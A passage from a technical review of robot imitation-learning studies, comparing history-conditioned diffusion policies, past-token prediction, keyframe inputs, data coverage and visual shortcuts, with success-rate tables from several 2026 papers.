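Their remedy is past-token prediction, which trains the policy to output the actions it has already taken as well as the ones to come:

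$$\hat a_{t-k:t+h} = \pi_\theta(o_{t-k:t}).$$

To save memory, they first train the image encoder as part of a policy that sees only a couple of frames. They then freeze the encoder, store its output for every recorded frame, and train the rest of the policy on long sequences of these outputs.

The extra outputs also allow a check while the robot is acting. The policy generates several candidate sequences, each containing a reconstruction of the past and a plan for the future. The robot already knows what it did, so it follows the candidate whose reconstruction is closest:

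$$\hat a^* = \arg\min_{\hat a} \sum_{\tau=t-k}^{t-1} \|\hat a_\tau - a_\tau\|^2.$$

Going from one candidate to five raised success by about 5% on three hard tasks, with policies trained on a limited computing budget.

Past-token prediction itself made a much larger difference. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs. The last two tasks are long and require memory. In the ALOHA task, for example, a robot arm moves a block to the middle of the table and then has to return it to where it started.

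| Policy | Push-T | Square | Tool hang | Transport | ALOHA | Long square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, no history | 67 | 79 | 51 | 60 | 28 | 12 |
| Diffusion, history | 59 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 3 |
| Diffusion, history and past-token prediction | 62 | 89 | 75 | 67 | 98 | 93 |
| Regression, no history | 64 | 19 | 14 | 48 | 43 | 0 |
| Regression, history | 31 | 78 | 40 | 51 | 100 | 89 |
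| Regression, history and past-token prediction | 40 | 74 | 41 | 63 | 99 | 90 |

Adding history lowered the plain diffusion policy's success on all six tasks, and past-token prediction then raised it above the no-history level on five. But the regression policies, which were expected to copy past actions, did better with history on five of the six tasks and hardly needed past-token prediction. The copying measured by the ratio apparently did them little harm.

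On four tasks with real robots, policies with past-token prediction succeeded 70% of the time on average, compared with 15% for policies without history. Policies with plain history almost never succeeded on three of the four tasks. These plain-history policies mostly failed because they grasped badly or placed objects inaccurately, whereas the policies without history replaced the wrong object or miscounted scoops.

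Past-token prediction does almost the opposite of the adversary that Wen and colleagues used to remove surplus information about the previous action from a policy's features. It would not help in the hazard example, because the light shows the previous action exactly. A policy could reconstruct its past perfectly and still follow the light, and every candidate would pass the check. Torne and colleagues assume that the observation history reveals everything relevant about the current state, which is not true in the hazard example. Where the assumption holds, as in the block task, remembering past movements can help the policy decide what to do next.

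### Histories that the demonstrations never contain

Sobol Mark and colleagues blame training data that covers too few histories. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and careful demonstrations contain only a few of them. A robot that misses a grasp twice has a history unlike anything in its training data, even if the scene in front of it looks ordinary. In Spencer and colleagues' terms, this would be the hard regime, where the learner reaches situations that the expert never visits.

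Plain history conditioning did not collapse in the simulated tasks, although earlier work suggested it would. One task, Fixed-Password, requires a robot to enter 1112134 on nine buttons whose positions change from run to run. After pressing a 1, the robot may have to press 1, 2 or 3 next, so it must keep track of its place in the sequence.

Sobol Mark and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from the policy's internal features how many buttons had been pressed so far. The classifier did well on new expert runs whether the policy's action chunks were 10 or 50 actions long. On the policy's own rollouts, its error grew 7.2 times with 10-action chunks and 2.9 times with 50-action chunks. Shorter chunks also made the history policy much worse at the task, but had little effect on an "oracle" policy that received the button count directly.

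A policy trained on chunks of 50 actions that carried out only 10 at a time still did much better than one trained on chunks of 10. The benefit therefore comes at least partly from what the policy learns, not just from acting for longer between observations. This is probably because a policy can predict the next few actions by continuing the current movement, but predicting the press after the current one requires keeping track of its place in the password.

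Longer chunks would not help the driver in the hazard example, because the light predicts the expert's action better than the camera does for every $k$. Its accuracy $k$ steps ahead is $0.5 + 0.45 \times 0.9^k$, and the camera's is $0.5 + 0.40 \times 0.9^k$.

Sobol Mark and colleagues next added a training loss for predicting the true number of buttons pressed. The task requires exactly this information, and an engineer could not normally give the policy so much help. Accuracy improved on unseen expert runs, but on rollouts it fell from 86% to 18%, close to the 14% expected from guessing among seven counts. Success, measured as the share of buttons pressed in the right order, fell from about 56% to 19%.

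So a policy can learn to recognize the right quantity on the expert's histories and still lose track of it on its own histories. The worse driving may explain part of the fall in accuracy, since a policy that makes more mistakes also produces stranger histories. The experiment is still strong evidence that a correct target is not enough to make an auxiliary loss safe. It is weaker evidence that coverage is the cause, because it rules out one alternative without changing the coverage.

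Adding demonstrations tests the effect of coverage more directly. On a task that involves swapping two mugs at a coffee machine, extra demonstrations at first made the plain history policy worse, perhaps because they added more varied behavior. With enough of them, the policy performed as well as the method that Sobol Mark and colleagues propose.

### Remembering only the key moments

That method, Big Picture Policies, shrinks the history instead of collecting more of it. The policy receives the current frame and a few keyframes, past frames that mark important events such as the robot picking up a mug. (Wen and colleagues used "keyframe" for recorded steps that deserve more weight in training, but here keyframes are inputs to the policy.) The policy then receives nearly the same input whether the robot fumbled three times before picking up the mug or got it on the first try.

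An engineer describes the event in a short prompt, and Gemini 3 Pro, a general vision-language model, checks the wrist-camera images once a second. If $\phi(o_t) = 1$ means that the model detects the event at time $t$, the keyframes are the moments when a detection begins:

$$\mathcal{K} = \{t : \phi(o_t) = 1 \text{ and } \phi(o_{t-1}) = 0\}.$$

The model takes three to five seconds to respond. During training, the policy receives only keyframes that are at least three seconds old, so it learns to act with this delay.

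Sobol Mark and colleagues compared four policies on a two-armed robot. The figures are success rates, except in the stacking puzzle, where they are the average share of the task completed.

| Policy | Drawer search | Marshmallows | Mug replacement | Stacking puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current frame | 11.1% | 40.0% | 0.0% | 6.5% |
| Plain history | 0.0% | 25.0% | 5.0% | 21.0% |
| Past-token prediction | 0.0% | 35.0% | 40.0% | 52.0% |
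| Keyframes | 33.3% | 65.0% | 60.0% | 56.0% |

The policy with keyframes did best on every task, though only slightly in the puzzle, which it and the policy with past-token prediction each finished in just 2 of 18 attempts. Past-token prediction helped where past movements reveal the state of the task, but not in the drawer search, where the arm pulls back the same way after finding a drawer empty as after failing to open one.

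The plain history policy sometimes made the motions of dropping marshmallows with nothing in its gripper. Sobol Mark and colleagues describe this as replaying the demonstrations regardless of what the cameras show. The behavior looks a lot like the copycat problem.

Keyframes can bring back the same weakness. Under the prompt for the marshmallow task, a drop counts if the gripper is open above the bowl and was closed before, whether or not a marshmallow fell in. The model sometimes counted a drop when the gripper had been empty, and the robot then pressed the "finished" button too early. Like the brake light, this kind of keyframe is reliable while the expert acts, because her drops usually contain marshmallows, but less reliable once the policy makes its own mistakes.

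The method also depends on someone knowing which events matter. In the mug task, success rose from 60% to 70% when Sobol Mark and colleagues replaced the model's keyframes with the first frame of the run, which shows the mug that must be removed.

### Nearly 200 policies with longer and longer histories

Four months later, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, argued that plain long histories have a worse reputation than they deserve. They trained nearly 200 policies on five simulated tasks. For each task they chose a default number of demonstrations, $N$, and also trained policies on half and twice as many.

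A short history is enough for three of the tasks: lifting a cube, fitting a square part onto a peg, and pushing a T-shaped block into position. The other two need memory. In push-and-return, a block starts on one of two sides, and the robot pushes it to the center, withdraws, and then has to push it back to its starting side. Grasp-and-return is the same, except that the robot picks up a brick instead of pushing a block.

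- Lifting worked at every history length, even with 25 demonstrations.
- Pushing the T and fitting the square part got worse with long histories when data was short. The loss shrank as the demonstrations increased.
- In push-and-return, long histories did worse than short ones with 24 demonstrations, but clearly better with 48 or 96.
- In grasp-and-return, long histories already worked well with 12.

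Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference between the last two tasks to how much error each one tolerates. The robot typically gripped the brick a centimeter or more off-center and still succeeded. When a pusher touches a block in the wrong place, the block turns and the error grows.

They also split success into two parts. A policy completes the manipulation if it brings the block to the center and then back to either side. Its contextual success is the share of those completed runs in which it chose the correct side:

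$$\text{contextual success} = \frac{\text{task success}}{\text{manipulation completion}}.$$

Long-history policies had high contextual success at every amount of data. Most of their failures happened because they could not push the block properly, so Agarwal and colleagues suggest that such policies fail at manipulation, not memory.

The measure leaves out every run in which the manipulation failed. Those are probably the runs with the strangest histories, where memory would be hardest. These tasks also require remembering only one bit, left or right, and guessing would be correct half the time. A policy that passes this test could still fail when it has more to remember, such as its place in a seven-digit password.

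Architecture made a large difference too. The usual design joins all the frames into one long vector and uses it to scale and shift the layers of the denoising network. Agarwal and colleagues instead used cross-attention, which keeps the frames separate and lets the network weight each one. Cross-attention helped policies with long histories most when data was scarce. A transformer of the kind Torne and colleagues used did badly on most of the simulated tasks, even after the experimenters enlarged it.

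Much as in Wang and colleagues' driving policies, longer histories lowered the loss on held-out demonstrations but also lowered the success rate when the usual design was trained on 50 demonstrations of the square task. Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as covariate shift and write that nobody has yet rigorously established how far causal confusion applies to diffusion policies.

For small datasets, they propose varying the history length during training. Training starts with short histories, gradually adds longer ones, and ends by using the full length 80% of the time. With half the usual data, this made long-history policies as good as the best short-history ones, an improvement of 1.25 to 2 times over the strongest plain version. Like the dropout that Bansal and colleagues applied to a car's past positions, this method forces the policy to act some of the time without its history.

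These results come from one training run per setting. In simulation, Agarwal and colleagues also ran rollouts of up to 13 saved versions of each policy and reported the best result. This favors settings whose versions vary a lot in performance.

### Where the three studies conflict

The policies that the three studies call plain or naive are quite different:

| | Torne and colleagues | Sobol Mark and colleagues | Agarwal and colleagues |
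|---|---|---|---|
| Usual history | 16 observations in simulation | 4 or 5 past frames, 1 to 8 seconds apart | up to 80 consecutive observations |
| Predicts past actions | no | no | yes |
| Image encoder | frozen after short-history training | trained on the whole history | trained on the whole history |
| Denoising network | transformer | transformer | convolutional, with cross-attention |

The "yes" in the third column explains part of the conflict. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the original 2023 diffusion policy already predicted past actions, so their plain policies include the remedy that Torne and colleagues tested as an addition. But when Agarwal and colleagues removed it, the policies did not collapse. Past-action prediction clearly helped policies with long histories on two tasks with the usual amount of data, and made less difference when data was scarce. The weak transformer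 may therefore explain more of the near-zero scores that Torne and colleagues reported than the lack of past-action prediction does.

The studies also disagree about freezing the encoder. Torne and colleagues treated it as a way to save memory without affecting performance. Sobol Mark and colleagues found that it lowered the Fixed-Password score from 55.5% to 43.5%. Agarwal and colleagues found that it helped on some tasks when the policy also predicted past actions, but not on push-and-return. The amount of data might explain the difference. A frozen encoder can't overfit to long histories, which matters with 50 or 100 demonstrations. With the 600 in Fixed-Password, its inability to learn new features may matter more.

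In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, policies succeeded on the square task in 176 of 200 runs with the test-time check and 175 without it. On the T-shaped block, the counts were 190 with the check and 188 without it. These policies already succeeded about 90% of the time, so they had less to gain than the partly trained ones in the original test.

The results conflict most sharply on a marshmallow task, in which the robot has to move exactly two handfuls into a bowl that may already contain some and then signal that it has finished. With 250 demonstrations, Sobol Mark and colleagues got 25% success using plain history and 65% using keyframes. Agarwal and colleagues adapted the task to their own robot and report high success using plain history with only 100 demonstrations, in 20 trials per policy.

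Neither the amount of data nor the architecture can explain this. The more successful team had fewer demonstrations, and on this task its transformer succeeded about as often as its other networks, although it bumped into the bowl more often. Past-action prediction isn't enough either, since Sobol Mark and colleagues reached only 35% with it.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the different robots may be responsible, and that even a clumsy grasp can succeed in a bowl full of marshmallows. The form of the history may also be responsible. They gave the policy 92 consecutive observations, while Sobol Mark and colleagues gave it four past frames covering 12 seconds. If the robot needed several attempts at the second handful, the first may have dropped out of that window, whereas a keyframe stays available until the end of the run. Running both kinds of history on the same robot would test this,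 but nobody has done so yet.

The evidence best fits a shortage of data, with a severity that depends on the task and the network. In both studies that varied the number of demonstrations, policies given plain history improved when they had enough demonstrations. That favors Spencer and colleagues' account over one in which the clone must first find the true causes. But "enough" ranged from a dozen demonstrations of grasp-and-return to several hundred of the mug task, and an engineer can't tell from held-out error whether a policy has had enough.

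### When the background changes instead

Robot policies also rely on visual cues such as the color of a wall, and researchers often call this causal confusion too. The shift in inputs has a different cause here, because a robot's mistakes change its history but not the color of the wall. An engineer can therefore detect a visual shortcut without letting the policy act, by recording the expert in front of a wall of a different color and measuring the policy's prediction error on those recordings. New expert recordings would not reveal that a policy relies on its own past actions, because the past actions in them are still the expert's.

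Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, tested a policy that had to pull a target book from a bookshelf, horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically if another book did. The demonstrations contained both movements equally often, but each usually occurred with a particular background color. In the tests, the background was always white, the color usually paired with pulling horizontally. The policy often pulled horizontally even when there was a book on top, which then fell, and it succeeded in 44% of 25 trials.

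Agia traced the failures back to the demonstrations that had encouraged them. For a demonstration $\xi$, the method estimates how the policy's average result would change if that demonstration counted for slightly more in training:

$$\Psi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\frac{R(\tau)}{T}\sum_{(x',a')\in\tau}\;\sum_{(x,a)\in\xi} I\big((x',a'),(x,a)\big)\right].$$

Here $\tau$ is a rollout of $T$ steps, and $R(\tau)$ is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. The term $I$ estimates how much the log-probability of $a'$, the action the policy took on observing $x'$, would rise if the demonstrated step $(x,a)$ were given extra weight. A demonstration gets a low score if it made the actions in failed rollouts more likely.

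Demonstrations of horizontal pulling in front of a white background scored lowest. Rebalancing the data according to these scores raised success to 84%. A rival method trained a classifier to tell successful runs from failed ones. The classifier apparently treated the stacked book as the cause of failure, since the book was present when the robot failed, but the robot should have been paying attention to that book.

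The same kind of shortcut affects vision-language-action models, which take a written instruction along with camera images and build on networks pretrained on large collections of pictures and text. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained one in simulation on two groups of tasks, one seen only from the left and the other only from the right, and then swapped the views. The model never completed the task it was instructed to do. 73% of the time, it carried out a task from the group it had seen from that view in training. This resembles the goal misgeneralization of the CoinRun agent, since the robot kept its skills but used them for the wrong purpose.

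Their remedy first trains two encoders on altered recordings. One learns to give similar outputs for the same movement under different viewpoints, backgrounds and lighting. The other learns to give similar outputs for different movements under the same conditions. The policy then learns to predict the first encoder's outputs for the coming frames, while a further loss discourages it from encoding the information that the second encoder captures. When the views were swapped, this policy succeeded 58% of the time and did the wrong group's task 5% of the time.

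Predicting the future was not enough by itself, since a version that predicted ordinary image features, with the same architecture and altered recordings, still never succeeded. On a real robot, a version that used the first encoder's output for the present instead of the future followed instructions 83.3% of the time, about as often as the full method (80.2%) and much more often than the basic model (29.7%). Most of the improvement therefore came from separating task from appearance.

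A visual shortcut can make the robot choose the wrong object without impairing its movements, whereas long histories spoiled its grasps. In *What Matters, When?*, Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026) added three objects of the target's color to a pick-and-place scene. The robot then picked up the right object only 39.2% of the time. When it did, it lifted the object in 93.8% of cases and, after lifting it, put it in the right place in 95.5%.

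Kim and colleagues' method depends on an engineer choosing in advance which changes of appearance the policy should ignore, much as the copycat remedies depend on a guess about the nuisance. Across changes of camera, lighting, background and image noise, their policy averaged 69.1% success, against 57.7% for the best rival, OpenVLA-OFT. In the original scenes, however, it achieved 81.6% against OpenVLA-OFT's 95.3%, so the method may also discard useful information.
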